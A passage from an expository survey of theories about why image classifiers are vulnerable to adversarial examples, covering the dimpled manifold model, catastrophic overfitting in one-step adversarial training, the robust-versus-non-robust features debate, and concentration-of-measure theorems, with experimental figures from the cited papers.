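This is hard to test on photographs, because nobody knows exactly where their manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore made their own data with a program that drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The manifold was everything the program could draw. They attacked a classifier with PGD and looked for the drawable letter nearest to each adversarial example. It was almost always the original letter,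 which means the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

They then attacked the classifier without leaving the manifold, by adjusting the program's settings instead of the pixels. These adversarial examples were harder to find, but they existed, so an attack can fool a network without leaving the manifold. As more training data lowered the classifier's ordinary test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search. Unrestricted attacks succeeded about as often however much data the classifier had, except when the team used adversarial training.

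Both findings limit how much it helps to move each input back to the nearest realistic image before classifying it. This would not fix on-manifold mistakes, and it requires an accurate model of the manifold. Several teams had built such defences by 2018, but according to Stutz and colleagues, adversarial training was the only defence shown to work well in practice.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, went further and proposed how the boundary comes to lie so close to the manifold. They compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet that training bends with small hammer blows, each moving the sheet towards the correct side of a misclassified picture. The blows push the sheet towards the manifold from whichever side it starts on, so the two lie close together within a few rounds of training. Training then makes shallow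 dimples in the sheet, downwards under the pictures of one class and upwards over those of the other. Every picture ends up on the correct side but very close to the boundary, so an attacker needs only a short step straight up or down from the manifold. Such a step looks like noise because it has little to do with the differences between realistic images.

The model also offers a possible reason why adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images. The training has to make the dimples deeper, so the boundary must bend more sharply between neighbouring pictures of different classes, which makes it harder to learn.

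In two and three dimensions, where the decision boundary can be plotted, it did cling to the manifold and then dimple. For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds it. On CIFAR-10 this gave a manifold of 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072. To measure how close the attacks were to perpendicular to the manifold, they divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. They also measured how much larger a perturbation had to be when it was confined to the manifold.

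| Images | Length ratio, random direction | Length ratio, actual attack | Extra distance for an on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

An on-manifold attack on CIFAR-10 had to go about six times as far, and its perturbations were recognisable, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make a bird. But much of that extra distance would be expected even if the boundary faced in a random direction. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any surface of k dimensions when k is much smaller than n. An attack confined to the surface would therefore have to go about √(n/k) times as far as an unconstrained one to cross a locally flat, randomly oriented boundary. Only the CIFAR-10 figure is higher than that, and not by much. So the experiments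 show that these networks are sensitive to changes that no realistic image contains, but they are weaker evidence that training shapes the boundary to fit the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the dimpled manifold model also doesn't explain transfer. They hope the answer lies in the shape of the manifold, which is the same for every network trained on the same kind of image. They offer no new defence.

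### Why one-step training fails

Of all these accounts, the linear one had the most practical influence. Its attack, FGSM, takes so little compute that researchers still try to use it in place of PGD for adversarial training. They keep running into catastrophic overfitting. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that, typically, accuracy against FGSM keeps rising during training while accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero.

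One-step training lowers the loss only on the altered picture at the far end of the gradient-sign step. The network can achieve this by becoming less sensitive throughout the budget, as the designers intend, but it can also do so by bending the loss surface. Suppose the loss rises over the first half of the step and then falls back to where it started. FGSM jumps over the rise and lands on a harmless picture, so the training loss is low and the errors in between go unpenalised. PGD finds those errors because it takes smaller steps.

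The experiments in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) support this account. In one run, the collapse came at around the 23rd pass through the training data, just as local linearity fell sharply and a gap opened between the losses under FGSM and PGD. The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the picture. There, the alignment between gradients at neighbouring points fell to 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Setting just one filter to zero brought the alignment back to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

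*SORA* (2026) lists several ways to delay or prevent the collapse: starting FGSM from a random point within the budget, adding a penalty to keep the gradients aligned, and adjusting the step size during training. Researchers agree less about the cause. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found with a simple network that keeping the loss locally linear may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a trigger hidden in its training data, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. *Catastrophic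 Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the network's weights. Multi-step training remains the standard method, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes the collapse as a central obstacle to anything faster.

The collapse also counts against the linear explanation. Training against FGSM can make a network much less linear around its training pictures, which should make it more robust if linearity causes the vulnerability. Instead, its accuracy under PGD falls to zero, while the networks that do resist PGD are more linear than ordinary ones. The tilted boundary explanation has more support, because changing the tilt of a linear classifier's boundary did change its vulnerability. For deep networks, however, nobody has found a more direct way to change the tilt than adversarial training.

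## Features that predict well but break under small changes

Linearity and a tilted boundary are faults in the classifier, but another explanation starts from the data. Photographs may contain faint patterns that help predict the label, even in new pictures, but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards a network for correct labels however it reaches them, so the network learns to use these patterns along with ears and wings, and an attacker only has to reverse the faint patterns. If this is right, networks are easy to fool partly because they have learned their task well.

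*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave this explanation its standard form and tested it in two experiments. The explanation developed from a toy model that mostly the same team had published a year earlier.

### One strong clue and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, imagined a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

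- x₁ equals the correct label y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d numbers comes from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the first number gives the right class 95% of the time, and each of the others does so only 51.2% of the time. But the average of those 10,000 others is centered 0.03 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Because that is three standard deviations from zero, the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

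An attacker who can change every number by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 cannot flip the sign of the strong clue, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can move each weak clue 0.06 towards the wrong class, which puts their average 0.03 on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that relies on the average is then right 0.1% of the time.

A cleverer combination of clues doesn't get round this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has, against this attacker, a robust accuracy of at most

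p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can reach at most 19%. The 19% comes about like this:

1. The strong clue is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs. A classifier that makes only 1% errors must overrule it on at least four fifths of them and follow the weak clues instead.
2. The attacker takes an input whose strong clue is right and reverses the weak ones. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong clue happens to be wrong.
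3. The classifier cannot tell the difference, so it again follows the weak clues at least four fifths of the time, and this time they mislead it.
4. It therefore gets at most a fifth of these inputs right. They make up 95% of the total, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. Where the strong clue was wrong to begin with, every clue now points to the wrong class.

A classifier that ignores the weak clues scores 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. More data would not reduce the conflict between the two, since the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with a slightly larger η, a support vector machine trained in the usual way has a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. When trained on attacked inputs, it relies on the strong clue and scores p on both.

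The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, where thousands of tiny changes add up. The toy model adds a good reason for a classifier to give weight to so many weak inputs. In linear classifiers for MNIST digits, ordinary training likewise gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only the pixels that correlated well with the label. As they put more pixels back, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

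Photographs may not impose the same conflict. The proof requires that an attacker can turn an input from one class into an ordinary input from the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this is hardly ever possible with standard image collections, because images from different classes that lie close together are too rare to appear in the test sets. A classifier could then be both accurate and robust on those sets, and the trade-off would not be intrinsic to the task, as human vision also suggests.

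Ordinary training may miss an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional case with a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary, where any standard loss leads to a fragile boundary and only adversarial training finds the robust one. This example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not whether they must conflict in photographs.

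### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels of +1 and −1, the product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct class. They then distinguish three cases:

- **Useful:** E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0. On average, the feature agrees with the label.
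- **Robustly useful:** E[ min over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0. The feature still agrees with the label on average after the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ(x).
- **Useful but non-robust:** the feature is useful, with ρ well above zero, but it is not robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the numerical example above, the strong clue has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The scaled average of the weak clues has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95. Ordinary training does not account for attacks, so it favours the average.

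A second worked case connects the definitions with tilted boundaries. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with the same spread. The best classifier divides its weight on each direction by the variance in that direction, so it is very sensitive to directions in which the data vary little. For small budgets, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training behaves as if each variance s were larger, namely

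s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

where λ is huge for a tiny budget and falls as the budget grows. With 1/λ = 0.1, for illustration, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, but a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier's weight on the low-variance direction shrinks almost fourteenfold, while its weight on the other hardly changes. Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting made classifiers rely on such directions. Here the direction carries real information about the class, and no amount of extra data would stop ordinary training from using it.

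### Filtering the training pictures

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training pictures should let ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training picture, pick another one at random as a starting point. Its own features then have nothing to do with the first picture's label.
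3. Adjust the pixels of the starting picture, over 1,000 steps, until the robust network's last layer before the class scores responds to it almost as it does to the original.
4. Give the result the original's label. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and test it on normal test images.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
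|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control makes this a good experiment by Woodward's standard. The filtering procedure and the type of training were the same in both cases, and robustness appeared only when a robust network was used to select which features to keep. Since the same training produced a much less vulnerable network on different pictures, the way people train networks is probably not the only cause of the vulnerability.

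The size of the effect depends on the test, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the filtered pictures and measured robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one. They report 12.4% with AutoAttack and 14.4% with PGD. Both figures are well above the near-zero score of an ordinary network but far below what adversarial training achieves.

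### Learning from wrong labels

The other experiment asks whether the perturbations themselves contain anything useful. Suppose an attack exploits only quirks of one network. Another network trained on those perturbations should then learn nothing that helps with normal pictures. The steps were:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training picture a wrong target class, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
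3. Use PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to alter the picture until the network gives it the target label.
4. Store the altered picture under that label. To a person it is still obviously a cat, and the label "deer" is simply wrong.
5. Train a new network on nothing but these pictures and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new network labelled 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with shifted targets, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, it labelled 87.9% correctly with random targets and 64.4% with shifted targets.

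The shifted version is the stricter test. When targets are random, an attack can add a trace of an ordinary, visible feature that matches the new label. Gabriel Goh showed that this leakage occurs but accounts for only a small part of the accuracy. When every cat is relabeled "deer", a network that learned from the visible cat features would call test cats "deer". The new network gave such shifted answers on 16.2% of test images and correct answers on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the pattern reversed. Only 5.8% of the answers were correct and 65.5% were shifted, presumably because small changes to a robust network's input cannot add much evidence for another class.

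The result also offers an explanation of transfer, which the dimpled manifold model lacked. Networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns for one network reverses them for others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted pictures. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often adversarial examples built against the original network also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

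### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. To attack a network f, he trained ten more networks of the same type and looked for a perturbation that keeps this sum low:

L(f, x, y_target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the ten other networks predicting the right one. This should remove whatever the networks share and leave only the quirks of f. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using his own perturbations and ordinary PGD.

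| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools f | Fools a new network | Correct answers after training on the perturbed pictures | Shifted answers after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations fool f almost every time, but they rarely transfer and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

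He also built a data set with no fragile patterns. Its pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% are mislabeled. A simple linear classifier can withstand very large perturbations on this data. A deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Overfitting to the wrong labels had made it fragile, much as in Tanay and Griffin's pictures with added noise.

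In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and narrowed their original claim. They said they had meant only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that all do, so repairing a network's other defects would not end the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and do not help a new network learn the correct classes, which strengthens the connection between transfer and learning. This is a fair defence of the narrower claim. But Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD weaken another part of their reply, that networks learn the fragile patterns in preference to the visible ones, because with an ℓ∞ budget the new network gave more shifted answers than correct ones.

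Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that every data distribution has non-robust features under the formal definition, which makes the term vacuous. For any robust feature, such as furriness, one can invent a twin that gives the same number on every natural picture but the opposite number if the picture contains a speck of noise that never occurs naturally. The twin is useful and non-robust, although nothing in the data is fragile. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raised a similar problem with features that combine a useful robust part and a useless fragile part. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition includes such features, but answered that the experiment with shifted labels rules them out as an explanation. An attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part paired with the wrong label, so a network trained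 on the attacked pictures would do badly on normal ones.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggested that the second network might be copying the first, since a network's mistakes reveal much about how it classifies. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's parameters. It could only be copying features, which is their own hypothesis, and useless features would not have produced good accuracy on normal pictures. Another explanation, based on superposition, is that the perturbations exploit interference between features that overlap inside the network.

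### Other ways of learning from the same pictures

Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should be useful to more than one kind of learning. They took CIFAR-10 pictures filtered by an ordinary network, which should contain mainly non-robust features, and used them to train networks by three methods that need no labels. The networks learned either to match two altered versions of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with the original pictures.

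The worst of these ratios was 0.307 for images filtered by an ordinary network and 0.791 for images filtered by a robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures were 0.134 and 0.672. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 sets had scored about the same (0.823 and 0.854) under ordinary training with labels. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture is the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

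This limits how widely the theory applies but doesn't refute it. A classifier trained with labels is vulnerable if it relies on fragile patterns, whether or not other methods would find them. Methods trained without labels are also unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting the label, so their failure to use these patterns is weak evidence that the patterns carry no information.

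Theorists have meanwhile tried to prove that learning from perturbations has to work. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* did so for training pictures that are all at right angles to one another, which real photographs are not. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped that requirement. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier. With the simplest loss, every training step adds a little of each picture in one class to the weights and subtracts a little of each picture in the other. The weights become a blend of the whole training set, and an attack that follows the weights adds some of that blend to the picture. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they proved that the perturbation of a picture x points roughly along

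Σₖ yₖ · Φ(x, xₖ) · xₖ

where xₖ and yₖ are the training pictures and their labels. With ReLU units, Φ is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden unit is active for both x and xₖ. A single speckled perturbation can thus contain traces of every training picture. A second network trained only on perturbations then agrees with the first on new pictures that meet three conditions, chiefly that they lie far enough from the decision boundary.

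The theorem explains why a network can learn so much from apparently meaningless pictures. It gives less support to the idea of a separate class of fragile features, because it holds for any data, including data with no fragile patterns. A blend of whole pictures also contains everything that distinguishes the classes, including visible features. The theorem proves only that the second network imitates the first, whether the first is right or wrong, which is close to Wallace's suggestion. It also assumes networks so wide that their parameters barely change during training.

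Results from simple models can be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a task with Gaussian data in which a classifier reaches perfect test accuracy after training on data that an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered, even if almost all the data are effectively mislabelled. Nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

### Real patterns or artefacts

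When a network follows a pattern that predicts the label, it may be responding to something real that people miss. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) connects this possibility with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about learning from experience. In the puzzle, something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. The emeralds examined so far fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet everyone expects emeralds to stay green. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practice. W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, because noticing some similarities helped our ancestors survive.

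A network has no such ancestry, so it may pick up regularities that are as reliable as the ones people use but that no person would think of. Buckner suggests that some sciences, possibly including the study of protein folding, could come to depend on these regularities even if the results gave people no feeling of understanding.

But a pattern can predict well without belonging to the objects in the picture. A lens flare, the bright shape made by reflections inside a camera, is a reliable sign of a strong light source, but the shape isn't in the scene. Buckner compares it with the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear near a sharp edge when it is approximated by a sum of smooth waves. He argues that researchers need a theory of deep learning's artefacts to tell which inscrutable patterns are real and which come from deep learning itself.

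The evidence on whether these patterns are artefacts is mixed. Networks trained on the relabelled pictures also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with somewhat different pictures (55% with random targets and 44% with shifted ones), so the patterns are not just accidents of one collection. However, the poor results with other learning methods are what we would expect if the patterns were artefacts. People may also be able to detect the patterns to some extent. In experiments that Buckner cites, attackers could fool people who saw a picture only briefly, and people did better than chance at guessing which labels networks had given to nonsense images.

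What counts as a mistake depends on how the true label is defined. Suppose an attacker in the toy model with ten thousand weak clues takes an input from class +1 whose strong clue is right and reverses its weak clues. Under the statistics of unaltered data, the strong clue favours +1 by 19 to 1, but the weak clues together typically favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. Anyone who knew those statistics and didn't suspect an attack would answer −1. Stutz and colleagues object to the toy model on similar grounds. They require an adversarial example to keep its true label according to the data distribution, and they show that the attack in the toy model can violate this requirement.

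A photograph's label depends on what was in front of the camera. If someone adds a pattern typical of deer to a photograph of a cat, the correct label is still "cat", even if the pattern predicts deer well in unaltered pictures. Whether a network should use the pattern in unaltered pictures is still an open question. If the pattern comes from the deer themselves, ignoring it wastes information. If it is an artefact, say of a camera that many deer photographers use, the network would lose some of its accuracy on unaltered pictures taken with a different camera. Andrew Ilyas argues in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the lower accuracy of robust models may be the more realistic figure for anyone who wants networks to recognise images as people do.

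### From naming the features to removing them

The theory suggests either removing non-robust features from the data or stopping networks from relying on them. Removing them by filtering requires a network that is already robust, and the network trained on the filtered pictures was less accurate than the one used to filter them. Its clean accuracy was 85.4% and its robust accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 90.8% and 70.9% for the original network. Adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features, though it lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and researchers were already using it before the theory existed. The theory plausibly explains why adversarial training works and why it lowers clean accuracy, but it has not improved the method.

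The definitions did not lead to a list of features because they provide a way to test a feature but no way to find one. A researcher can measure how useful a given feature is and then attack it, but any function of a picture's 3,072 numbers is a possible feature. Ilyas and colleagues could read the features that a particular network used from its last layer before the class scores. They had no access to features the network didn't use, so they could only start from random pictures and assume that the features they weren't adjusting would stay uninformative.

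Fragile features are easy to delete when each one is a separate input. In the toy model, one can drop the weak clues, and Tsipras and colleagues did roughly the same with linear classifiers for MNIST by leaving out pixels. Deletion is harder in a photograph, where the pixels that show a cat's ear also carry the faint pattern. One compromise is to blur away fine detail, but Communications of the ACM reports that removing such detail made networks less accurate. Defense-GAN, which rebuilt pictures without fine detail, worked as a defence for a while, until attackers defeated it with larger-scale changes.

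Even a complete list of fragile patterns might not be enough to make a network robust. Nakkiran's black and white squares have no fragile patterns to delete, yet overfitting still made a network vulnerable. Adversarially trained networks also tend to make the opposite mistake and give completely different pictures the same label. Oscar Deniz, whose team analysed the problem statistically, told Communications of the ACM that he thinks it lies in current forms of machine learning, not in the data. Li and colleagues think it lies in both, and suggest adversarial training that combines several learning methods.

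The relabelling experiment did reveal a new way to make networks fail. Nakkiran pointed out that it also works in reverse, on correctly labelled pictures. An attacker who can imperceptibly alter every CIFAR-10 training picture, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, could make the trained network call cats "birds", dogs "deer", and so on for the other classes, about 44% of the time.

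## High-dimensional geometry and concentration of measure

In 2018, several teams suggested that adversarial examples might be inevitable for every classifier, even one that avoids tilted boundaries and fragile features, because of how volume is distributed in high-dimensional spaces. If this is true of photographs, it would explain the failure to build a robust network. Their theorems are correct, but they assume properties of the data that photographs do not seem to have.

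### Why most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1. For a random point, each square therefore averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so a random point on a globe is often well north or south of the equator. In 500 dimensions it is only 0.045. If one coordinate is the height above the equator, about 95% of the surface then lies within 0.09 of the equator. This is true of every equator, because any direction can serve as north.

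On an ordinary globe, a round cap centred on the north pole that covers 1% of the surface extends down to a latitude of about 79°. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface is near the pole that the cap must extend to about 6°, a height of 0.104 on a sphere of radius 1. Most of the surface outside the cap is close to the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.1 from the cap, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

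Painting spots or stripes with the same total area as the cap would bring the paint closer to the rest of the sphere, because a classical theorem called an isoperimetric inequality shows that no shape of a given area stays farther from the rest than a cap does. So in 500 dimensions, any set that covers 1% of the sphere is within about 0.1 of a typical point. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small. If the painted set consists of the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, almost every input is close to an error.

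### One sphere inside another

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this geometry into a classification task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere it is on. A classifier can do this perfectly and robustly by comparing the point's distance from the centre with a threshold such as 1.15.

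They proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 0.104. Doubling the distance requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns each point to the sphere after every step, so its class stays the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the original points. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

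They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, the average distance from a data point to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. So on this task, the error rate and the dimension determine how vulnerable a network is, and the architecture hardly matters. This result answers Woodward's "what if things had been different" questions well.

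One of the three designs shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors everywhere. It rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates and compares the result with 1. It is perfect if and only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the weights were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. On a random point, the effects of the weights that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards directions where the weights are too large.

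With fresh data at every step, the same design learned 500 correct weights and had no adversarial examples. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from correct weights and continued with ordinary training, the average loss kept falling, yet after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data. The geometry therefore determines how close any errors are, but it doesn't force a classifier to make them.

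### Three general theorems

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution. They use a concentration function α(b), which is the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. The theorem assumes that:

- the inputs come from a distribution for which α(b) is small at a small distance b;
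- the classifier's ordinary error rate μ is greater than α(b);
- an adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong by that input's own true label, so a perfect classifier has none.

It follows that more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error, and almost all lie within about twice that distance. To prove the first claim, suppose at least half of the inputs were farther than b from every error. Because that set is so large, the share of inputs farther than b from it is at most α(b), which is too small to contain all the errors. So some error lies within b of the set, which is a contradiction.

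In the standard examples, such as the sphere and the normal distribution, α(b) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂ · b² · n) for some constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. An attacker needs to move inputs by only √( ln(k₁/μ) / (k₂ · n) ) to cause errors on half of them, and this distance shrinks as the dimension n grows. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images have such a distribution.

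Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did not need the classifier to make errors. They count any nearby change of label, and assume that:

- inputs lie in a cube where every value runs from 0 to 1, as pixel values do;
- the probability density of the class under attack never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that its pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube;
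- the classifier gives a label to every point in the cube, including pictures of pure noise;
- the label in question covers at most half of the cube's volume.

Then, for an ℓ2 budget of ε, the share of the class that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to get wrong is at least

1 − U · exp(−π·ε²) / (2π·ε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the guaranteed probability is over 99%, and for images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the cube's diagonal is about 55. But the result depends heavily on U. If each of the 3,072 values varies over only half of its range within a class, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, far above the usual budget of 0.5. The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ attacks on the cube, because the formula is the same but an ℓ∞ distance can never exceed 1.

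Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, described the data by how someone might generate them. Modern image generators start from a list of random numbers and turn it into a picture. The theorem assumes that:

- the list contains d independent numbers from a standard bell curve;
- the generator is smooth, so that moving the list by a distance t changes the picture by at most L · t (a weaker form of smoothness is enough);
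- no label covers more than half of the pictures.

The share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp( −(η/L)² / 2 )

With η = 2L this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled to have a typical length of √d, 2L is a small change whenever L is much smaller than √d. The generator could also have produced the altered picture, so the attack doesn't have to leave the data manifold. A related bound on the average distance holds even if the generator only approximates the real data.

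Fawzi and colleagues also derived an explanation for transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, the share on which a single perturbation changes both labels is at least the same expression minus 2δ. If the assumptions hold, two accurate classifiers must therefore have many adversarial perturbations in common.

Shafahi and colleagues listed some ways around their theorem. The data could have an extremely high density, or might be describable with fewer dimensions. A classifier could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, though an attacker could still push pictures into that region. Finding the nearby errors might also take too much computation. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules out this last possibility for data whose input values are independent, by giving a polynomial-time attack. That result does not cover photographs, because their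 neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

### Errors in noise and errors nearby

One version of the argument needs no assumption about photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every input value of a picture. If the decision boundary near the picture is flat and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

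−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the noise has σ = 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a picture, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away, or 24 times as far. So when a network makes occasional mistakes under heavy noise, we should expect it to also misclassify a picture so close to the original that the difference is invisible.

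The boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and compared it with the distance to the closest error PGD could find. Most pictures fell close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

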